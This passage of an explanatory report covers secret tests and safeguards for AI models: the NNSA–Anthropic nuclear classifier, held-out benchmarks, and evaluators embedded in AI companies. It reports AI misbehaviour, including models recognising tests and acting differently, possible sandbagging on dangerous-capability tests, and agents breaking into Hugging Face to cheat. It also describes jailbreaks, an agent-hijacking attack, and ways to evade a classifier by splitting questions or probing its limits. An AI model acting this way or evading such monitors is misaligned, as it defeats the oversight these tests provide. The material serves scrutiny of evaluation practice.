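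The researchers treated this as a security flaw. They told the software makers and DNA manufacturers privately, worked with them on patches, and published only after the patches were in use. Some of the makers' staff became co-authors. Before the patches, the four programs caught nearly all the toxins in their natural form but missed many of the redesigned versions. Afterwards, they flagged on average about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work, based on computer predictions. The researchers did not make the toxins, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3 per cent would have been harmful.

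The researchers could have sent the makers a single sentence warning them about redesigned toxins. This would have been enough of a hint to start work. But the makers also needed examples, to see which ones their programs missed and to check that a patch caught more of them without rejecting too many harmless orders. Harmless stand-ins might have served for some of this work, though they could not have shown how well a program recognised the actual toxins. (Some screening systems encrypt their list of hazards. That protects the list, but a program with an encrypted list can still miss a redesigned toxin.)

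Publication raised another problem because other scientists normally expect to see the data behind a paper. The journal Science agreed to publish the paper without the sensitive data and code, which are held by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers according to how much harm it could do. Applicants give their name, employer and reason for wanting access, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. Those approved sign an agreement on how they will use the material, which can include a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

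IBBIS has therefore become a threat custodian, using a committee and contracts where a government would use clearances and criminal law. This suits a field whose companies and researchers work in many countries, and it avoids a nationality rule like the one CGN faced. But it gives weaker protection, because IBBIS can't prosecute someone who leaks the data, though a contract may let it sue them, and its committee has to judge applicants without the police and intelligence records a government could consult.

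Anyone who reads the paper still learns that redesigned sequences could once get past the screening, so a manufacturer that hasn't installed a patch is more exposed than it was before publication. The researchers reduced this risk by getting the patches out before publishing. This was possible because fairly few companies make the screening software, and those companies wanted to fix it.

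## Nuclear weapons knowledge in AI models

Anthropic, an American AI company, has tried to reduce a hazard in its Claude language models without learning exactly what the hazard is. Language models learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Some of Claude's answers might help somebody build a nuclear weapon. Government experts are best able to judge which answers are dangerous, but they may not tell the company everything they know. Anthropic added a filter that looks for worrying conversations but does not change what the model knows.

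### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear materials they need, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified or removed from the category. Most other secrets become classified only if the government owns, produced or controls the information and an authorised official decides to classify it. The Act sets neither condition for Restricted Data. A weapon design can therefore be restricted from the moment someone works it out, even in a private office, which is why people often call such information "born secret".

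In 1979 the government used the Act to try to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. As a result, no appeals court decided how far the Act can restrict information that private citizens work out for themselves.

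An AI developer that tested its model for this knowledge on its own would have trouble marking the answers. If Anthropic's staff asked Claude for the dimensions of a weapon component, they could not tell whether a plausible answer was right without the correct figures, which are Restricted Data. Hiring a retired weapons designer would not help much, because the designer would disclose Restricted Data by confirming a correct answer. A language model can also give many different answers to the same question, and a marker who rejected all but one would reveal the correct one.

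The developer might also create restricted information without realising it. If a model combined public facts into an accurate design, the company's computers could hold Restricted Data that nobody there had permission to read or enough knowledge to recognise. How the law would treat a language model's output is uncertain, but a cautious company has good reason not to look for such output without the government's involvement.

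Anthropic stated in its May 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4 that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own, but it described its biological tests in some detail. In one, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those with only basic internet resources. Outsiders can debate whether such small groups prove much, but they have no results to examine for nuclear weapons.

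### From secret tests to a list of indicators

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, had the knowledge and clearances that Anthropic lacked. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 dates the formal partnership to February 2024, so the two sides may have spent the weeks in between making arrangements.

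The NNSA conducted red teaming, in which experts try to make a system do things it should not, in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic believed this was a first for a model of that capability. Officials could keep their questions secret more easily than with a reactor design, because the company could give them a working product to question in private.

After about a year of these tests, the two organisations began to work on a defence. Information passed between them as follows:

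| Sender | What it passed on | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models for testing | Its users' conversations |
| NNSA | General metrics and guidance | Detailed results |
| NNSA | A list of risk indicators and some example prompts | The classified knowledge behind them |
| Anthropic | Hundreds of invented prompts and the classifier's scores for them | Its users' conversations |
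| NNSA | Whether the labels were right, with feedback | Any classified reasons |

Anthropic wrote in the same report that the NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" from its tests. This makes sense given the difficulty with marking. If the company learned what share of the questions Claude had answered correctly, but not which ones or what the answers were, it could roughly judge how worried to be while learning very little about weapons.

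The NNSA designed the list of indicators to separate conversations that might concern weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled, so its readers could not share it freely, but it was not classified. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the NNSA had written it at a level that let the company's staff read it and build defences from it.

The list is therefore a derived requirement. The NNSA was the threat custodian and assessor, and Anthropic was the design owner and operator. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The company compares it to an email spam filter that looks for potentially harmful nuclear conversations instead of junk mail.

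Anthropic could do this without the disclosure that a software repair usually requires, because a filter needs to identify only the subject and purpose of a conversation, not whether Claude's answer is correct. An official can say that a certain combination of questions is suspicious without supplying the answers.

But the classifier is limited by the NNSA's list of warning signs. If the NNSA left one out, Anthropic's engineers would probably not notice. Someone might also split a weapons project into questions that each look like ordinary engineering. The NNSA would have to anticipate that, or Anthropic would have to detect it some other way.

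Anyone who obtained the list could also learn something about what the government considers important, and could try to avoid the indicators. The classifier's behaviour might reveal a little more. Users learn nothing from a classifier that only alerts the company's staff, but if it blocks an answer, they know that a question exceeded some limit. With enough attempts, a user could begin to work out where that limit is, as the scanner manufacturer could with the secret mass of explosive.

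### Testing with invented conversations

Anthropic would not share users' private conversations with the NNSA, so the NNSA could not check the classifier's labels on real conversations, which would have been the obvious way to find out whether it worked. The NNSA also could not share everything it knew about suspicious requests. Most of the arrangements for nuclear plants had to protect only the government's secrets, but here each side had information it needed to keep from the other.

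Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which are artificial examples of user messages. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from them, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 and gives privacy as the company's reason for using synthetic prompts. Anthropic ran the classifier on the prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

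Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that the classifier missed as harmless conversations that it had wrongly flagged, then corrected this.

These percentages imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the same errors made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. If the total was only slightly above 300, there were roughly 230 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 12, and about 85 harmless ones.

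Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low rate of false alarms, which matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose ten out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects come from people who want a weapon, and the classifier detects 94.8 per cent of those ten.

| True false alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms among 85 harmless prompts | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flagged conversations that are dangerous |
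|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | About 100 | About 9% |
| 1% | 43% | About 1,000 | About 0.9% |
| 3.5% | 5% | About 3,500 | About 0.3% |

A perfect result on 85 prompts is quite likely at the two lower rates and possible but unlikely at the highest. Yet the company's reviewers would have to review about 35 times as many harmless conversations at 3.5 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. The overall figure of 96.2 per cent is even less useful, because nearly three-quarters of the prompts in that test were harmful.

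The repeated cycles might also have inflated the results, because the classifier may have overfitted to the prompts if Anthropic adjusted it and then tested it on the same ones. Anthropic did not report whether its final figures came from new prompts, though it called the test preliminary.

### What happened with real users

By August 2025 Anthropic had begun using the classifier to monitor a percentage of Claude's conversations. The company found that real conversations were more complicated than the invented ones and many fell into grey areas. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. The test had produced no such mistakes, probably because few of the invented prompts resembled discussions of a political crisis.

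Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The additional context showed that the users were discussing current affairs. Using two stages makes sense if the first produces many false alarms, since the second only has to review flagged conversations. However, the second stage can't recover a dangerous conversation that the first missed.

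The company also described a case in which the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its own red teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than one they had prepared for. However, they were making obviously worrying requests as part of their routine work, and somebody who wanted a weapon would have good reason to hide that intention. Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no detection or false alarm rates for it. A detection rate would be very hard to obtain because nobody has a list of the dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

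### Whether there was anything to protect

In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a report for WIRED, Gault (2025) asked whether Anthropic's efforts would work. One critic was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, who has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute's summary of her view, the promise is "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

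Her argument also makes the NNSA's tests harder to interpret. If the testers had found that Claude gave no useful help with a weapon, this might have meant that the model knew nothing useful or that the testers had not asked the right questions. The two explanations lead to different conclusions about the next model, which may have learned from more data. An outsider could try to tell which was right by reading the questions, but they are secret.

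A model can sometimes work out useful things that nobody has published, so it is not limited to repeating what it has read. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) described a test using unpublished RNA sequences, in which the model had to learn from some measurements, predict others and design new sequences. On average it did better than three-quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken the test. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because the model received experimental data to learn from, and few people outside a weapons programme would have anything equivalent to give it.

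Even without secret information, a model could help someone by explaining published physics they could not otherwise follow or by finding mistakes in their calculations. The NNSA's tests could show how much this would help, and Khlaaf's argument doesn't settle the question without such tests.

Another reason to doubt the risk is that a weapon needs nuclear material, which is very hard to get. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies that includes Anthropic, held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. It concluded in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* that a malicious actor's main obstacle was access to high-quality material rather than dangerous knowledge.

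This argument is strong for individuals and small groups but weaker for a government that already has material or can make it. The Claude Opus 4 report includes such cases in its more advanced threat model, which concerns a state programme with moderate resources that might use AI to design new weapons or speed up existing work. A classifier might help if the programme's staff used Claude directly, but they could probably disguise their purpose better than most users.

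The possible harm is large enough to justify a precaution with few drawbacks, even if the chance of preventing the harm is small. The classifier seems to have fairly few drawbacks, provided that Anthropic handles its false alarms well and nuclear engineering students can still get help with their coursework. The critics have a stronger case against treating the classifier as proof that Claude is safe.

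### Trusting results that outsiders cannot inspect

Anthropic doesn't publish the NNSA's results and did not disclose them when it first announced the tests in November 2024. Its national security policy lead, Marina Favaro, told Axios that developers need the government's expertise to evaluate some national security risks. That is a good reason to involve the NNSA, but it doesn't let anyone else check the work.

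Both organisations also benefit if the partnership looks successful. Anthropic sells its models to the government and wants customers to think the models are safe, and the NNSA can show that its expertise is relevant to a new technology. This could affect which results they emphasise even if both are honest. However, the NNSA has no obvious reason to want Claude to give away weapons information, so it is probably a more demanding judge of that than a laboratory chosen by Anthropic would be.

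Some disclosures would help without revealing much about weapons. The NNSA could publish how many questions it asked, how many days it spent on each model, and whether it tested versions of Claude without their normal safeguards. Anthropic could publish how many real conversations the classifier flagged and how many of those were harmless. A cleared reviewer from outside both organisations could read the secret results and write a public account, as GAO did when it examined how the NRC revised its design basis threat.

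### Other developers and later models

In August 2025 Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that those companies could easily implement the tool. But each company would need permission to read the controlled list, and the classifier might perform differently on another company's users. The classifier would also do little to safeguard a model that people can download and run on their own computers, because the developer would not see the conversations.

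In its own published research on nuclear risks, the Frontier Model Forum looked at the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of facilities rather than weapons development. Its experts thought it was difficult to make progress on a weapon without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum was concerned that AI might piece together scattered public information about a plant's layout or suppliers, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff.

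The Forum acknowledges that much of the detailed information about how nuclear plants protect themselves is restricted, and it would like tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Such tests might show whether a model can assemble an attack plan from public documents, but someone who has seen the plant's real defences would have to judge whether the plan would work.

It also mentions removing certain information from models. This would come closer to fixing the underlying weakness than placing a filter in front of the model would. A developer could remove broad subjects without reading any secret list, but the model would then be less useful to reactor engineers and doctors. Removing only the dangerous parts would require somebody to identify them. The Forum treats the effectiveness of filtering training data as an open research question.

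Anthropic's public reports have since become less informative about nuclear weapons. The report for Claude Opus 4 grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, still had a heading for radiological and nuclear risks. The July report on Claude Opus 5 has headings for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear ones. Anthropic's summary for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 likewise describes protections against chemical and biological misuse.

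The change may only reflect how Anthropic now organises its reports, and it doesn't show that the NNSA stopped testing or that the company switched off the classifier. But readers can no longer tell from the newer reports whether anyone has assessed the model for nuclear risks.

Anthropic's relations with the government have also become more complicated. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, although The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reports that the White House approved a separate arrangement with the NSA. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. This restriction was similar to the one that kept NIMCA from CGN's engineers, but it applied to the product instead of a document. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems,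 official says* (2026) reports that an official that month described recent tests in which the company and intelligence agencies had used another of its models to look for weaknesses in secure government computers.

Those tests were about computer security, so they don't establish that the nuclear partnership continues. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists, under October 2026, a commitment of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, but that doesn't establish it either. The NNSA may now find it easier to host tests of models' nuclear knowledge, though. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud computing environment with Amazon Web Services for Secret information that is also Restricted Data. Amazon had already helped Anthropic prepare Claude for government use in 2024.

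Continued testing would matter more than the original results. The two models named in 2024 are much less capable than Claude Opus 5, and a finding that they gave little help with a weapon would be almost no evidence about their successors. The NNSA's original indicators may also become less useful, because people can ask a more capable model to do a whole calculation instead of explaining each step, and their conversations may then contain fewer of those signs.

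## Undisclosed tests of AI models

The NNSA kept its weapons questions from Anthropic by testing Claude in a Top Secret environment. Other organisations that want to hide at least some questions from the companies whose models they test usually have less control, because they often have to send those questions to the companies' own computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, are government bodies that check whether new models could help people with hacking, biological weapons and similar dangers. Private organisations that keep benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, have the same problem.

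### What the institutes receive and report

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access the company gave AISI to test its safeguards against biological misuse. AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of OpenAI's models with some guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off certain protections during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI could find weaknesses faster with these advantages, which a real attacker would not have.

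The institutes withhold many of their test questions and much of their method. In February 2024 AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. In 2025 CAISI used both private and public benchmarks to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Developers get detailed reports about weaknesses in their safeguards. It is harder to tell how much they learn about tests of what a model can do, because the published summaries are short. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 listed both institutes as having tested the model for dangerous capabilities but did not give their results.

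The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), publishes even less. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader. Two former officials said that CAISSI staff now give informal reports to a White House office.

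### Classified tests under the 2026 executive order

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they seem free to withhold the questions, the threshold and the score.

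Companies take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1 as the deadline for defining a covered model. The White House finished its testing framework at about that time but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results, or even disclose that a test took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive".

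Government testing before release nevertheless seems to be routine for the strongest American models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The official did not say the tests were classified. Without a list of participants, outsiders cannot count the models that have gone through the classified benchmark.

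AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but not Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. National restrictions can therefore exclude assessors as well as designers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order spreads the work of developing the benchmark across three agencies, so authority is less concentrated than the federation suggests, but one official still makes the final decision. The federation proposes adding assessors from government-funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already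 have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. These assessors would resemble the second cleared reviewer that could have checked the interpretation of the threat for CGN's reactor.

### Sending the test to the developer

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on servers they control, because anyone who obtained a model could copy it. An assessor therefore has to send each question to the developer.

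Hacking tests reveal more to the model's developer than single questions do. Suppose AISI asks a model to break into a practice network. The model replies with a command, AISI's computer runs it and returns the result, and this continues for hundreds of steps. By the end, the developer's servers have handled the instructions, the lists of files, the error messages and, if the model succeeded, a complete solution.

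An assessor can ask for zero data retention, an agreement that the developer will not store the prompts or the answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company provides this "where needed". The assessor normally has to trust the developer to keep the agreement, though secure hardware may offer a way to check. Zero data retention may also conflict with the developer's safety monitoring, because an assessor's questions about biological weapons look much like the conversations the developer most wants to record.

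The contract excerpts that OpenAI published mainly protect OpenAI's secrets. The assessor's "work product" and the answers from unreleased models count as OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor needs written approval before publishing. The excerpts don't define "work product", so it is unclear whether a test the assessor wrote beforehand would count. They also don't specifically forbid OpenAI from training on the assessor's questions, although other parts of the contracts may.

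The problem disappears if the assessor can run the model on its own machines. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. American companies would have to trust an assessor with their most valuable files before it could test their leading models this way.

### Training on the test

A developer can train on a test by accident. If somebody posts a question and its answer on a web page, the next model may memorise it. Test writers often add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove the page from their training data. This doesn't always work. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had a canary string, but in 2023 OpenAI disclosed that parts of the collection had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake. The company left BIG-bench out of its published results.

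A developer can deliberately prepare a model for a test without copying the questions. If the developer knows that the test concentrates on one branch of mathematics, it can pay mathematicians to write thousands of similar problems and train the model on them. The model may get better at those problems, but its score will then overstate its ability in the rest of mathematics, much as the museum's door resists the twelve tools on the list better than it resists other tools.

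A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities. If the developer knew the questions in a hacking test, it could train the model to refuse or fail those questions while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. An assessor might then wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. Its problems were original and mostly unpublished, and many would take a specialist hours or days to solve. In December OpenAI said that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

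In January 2025 an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, accepted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. There was only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them.

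OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, and Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of them as a held-out set. OpenAI would still receive those 50 questions, as it would whenever anybody tested its models on them. If a model did much better on the other 250 problems than on the held-out set, this would suggest that OpenAI had trained on the 250.

A set of 50 can detect only a large difference. For a model that truly solves a quarter of all such problems, the calculation is:

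1. The standard deviation of its score on 50 problems is √(0.25 × 0.75/50), or 6.1 percentage points.
2. On 250 problems it is √(0.25 × 0.75/250), or 2.7 points.
3. The standard deviation of the gap between the two scores is √(6.1² + 2.7²), or 6.7 points.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only for a gap of more than about 13 points, or two standard deviations. If training on the 250 problems had enabled the model to solve 20 more of them, its score would have risen by 8 points, and Epoch usually could not have distinguished that rise from luck.

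When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent. This does not prove that OpenAI had exaggerated. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and that the two tests had used different selections of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

A later result is more reassuring. In January 2026 Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on 48 harder problems. The model solved 10 of the 20 whose solutions Epoch had withheld and 5 of the 28 for which OpenAI had the solutions. The withheld problems may have been easier, but heavy training on the other 28 would likely have produced the opposite result. Epoch would have faced fewer questions if it had created the held-out set and disclosed the funding before anyone announced a score.

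### ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles

ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, divides its test material more explicitly. In its best-known puzzles, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Some puzzles are public, and developers may train on them. ARC Prize sends other, semi-private puzzles to commercial models and accepts that the companies running the models could have seen them. It reserves the fully private puzzles for a competition in which contestants submit their programs and the organisers run them offline.

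No developer owns the hidden puzzles, unlike the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned. By calling the set "semi-private", ARC Prize also discloses a weakness that readers might otherwise miss. In the second version of its puzzles, released in 2025, ARC Prize made the public and hidden evaluation sets about equally difficult, so a much better score on the public set would suggest that a model had learned those particular puzzles.

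A model's output sometimes suggests that it was trained on material similar to a test. ARC Prize represents the colours in its puzzles as digits, and in late 2025 it noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning although they were not in the prompt. This suggests that Gemini 3 was trained on a lot of ARC material. It doesn't show that any hidden puzzles had leaked, because the public ones use the same colours.

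ARC Prize can't apply its strictest protection to the models people most want to compare. If a company won't hand over its model, ARC Prize can give the model only the semi-private test, so the best-known scores come from puzzles that could have been exposed.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because tests often have recognisable features, such as an invented company with very few files or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to limit their emissions properly only during tests, but a model could come to behave well only during tests without anyone having programmed it to.

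Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given a random example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. The experiment shows that models can often tell the difference when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour because of it.

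Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo thought that, without much more work, it could learn little from its results about how the model behaves elsewhere.

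Models may also search for the hidden contents of a test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that can take actions on computers, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes this as an attempt to cheat on the test. An assessor now has to protect hidden answers from the model as well as its developer.

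### How much to tell the developer

The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that leading AI companies wanted to know which tests AISI was running, how long they would take and how AISI would give feedback. The UK government replied that it would share findings as appropriate, and that it expected companies to deal with any risks before launch.

An institute has good reasons to give the developer only a verdict. It can then use the same questions on the next model and compare the two, and the developer cannot train on examples it never receives. Some questions are also hazardous. For example, an expert's question about how to get past a difficult step in making a weapon may reveal which step matters.

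A developer can do little if it learns only that its model failed a test. CAISI, for example, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites for its user, and found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and this attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI how the attack worked, so OpenAI's engineers did not have to search the whole product for the flaws. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

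AISI likewise gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its biological safeguards. Some described universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on many different questions. OpenAI used a set of these both to improve its monitoring system and to measure the improvement. Success on that set would be weak evidence about jailbreaks AISI hadn't yet found, since OpenAI might have fitted the monitors to the examples. But AISI kept looking for new jailbreaks as OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Towards the end it needed sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, which is better evidence that the safeguards had improved.

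These cases involved flaws in safeguards, and somebody has to describe such flaws before they can be fixed, as with most software flaws. The argument for giving examples is weaker when the problem is information the model has learned. If a model gives dangerous help with viruses, its developer can filter the training data, train the model to refuse or add a classifier. The developer needs to know which subjects and kinds of help are involved, but it can write its own examples. The NNSA's list of indicators was a compromise of this sort.

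An institute could also retire part of its test after each use. If it had 100 questions on hacking, it might show the developer 20 of them with the model's answers, replace those 20, and keep the other 80. The developer would see what went wrong, and the institute would still have a useful test. It would have to pay experts to keep writing new questions, which may be difficult on CAISI's budget.

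Complete secrecy also makes it harder to catch a broken test, which can make a capable model look harmless. For example, the practice network might have a faulty connection, or the assessor's software might cut off the model's longest answers. The developer's engineers might spot the fault if they could read the transcripts. If they saw only a low danger score, they would lack the information to notice the mistake and have little reason to look for it.

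### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to independent auditors or evaluators.

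Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the danger also depends on things that no set of questions can measure, such as whether the company monitors all its models and how it responds to a warning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) nevertheless warns that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies largely ignored their findings.

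Most of the secrets now belong to the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. The two companies' terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits on publication |
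|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access roughly like that of Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and records | OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence to publish what employees tell it |
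| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms at Anthropic. It adds that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic became more open during negotiations.

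Anthropic has also hired Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation work. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. According to Tom's Guide, some evaluators used an open letter to object to embedding anyone who does other major business with the company under examination. Wackenhut had a similar conflict of interest when its mock attackers tested its own guards.

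### Redactions and restricted access

METR has already shown what an outsider with good access can contribute. In November 2026 it published the results of an earlier project, separate from the September pledge, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year before.

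Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially harmful and show competitors how to go faster.

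That is a reasonable argument for some redactions, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how many of them it justifies. METR at least remained free to disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR reached this view after reading a private version of the report, so the public gained a second opinion that nobody could have formed from the published version.

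OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The participants are Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

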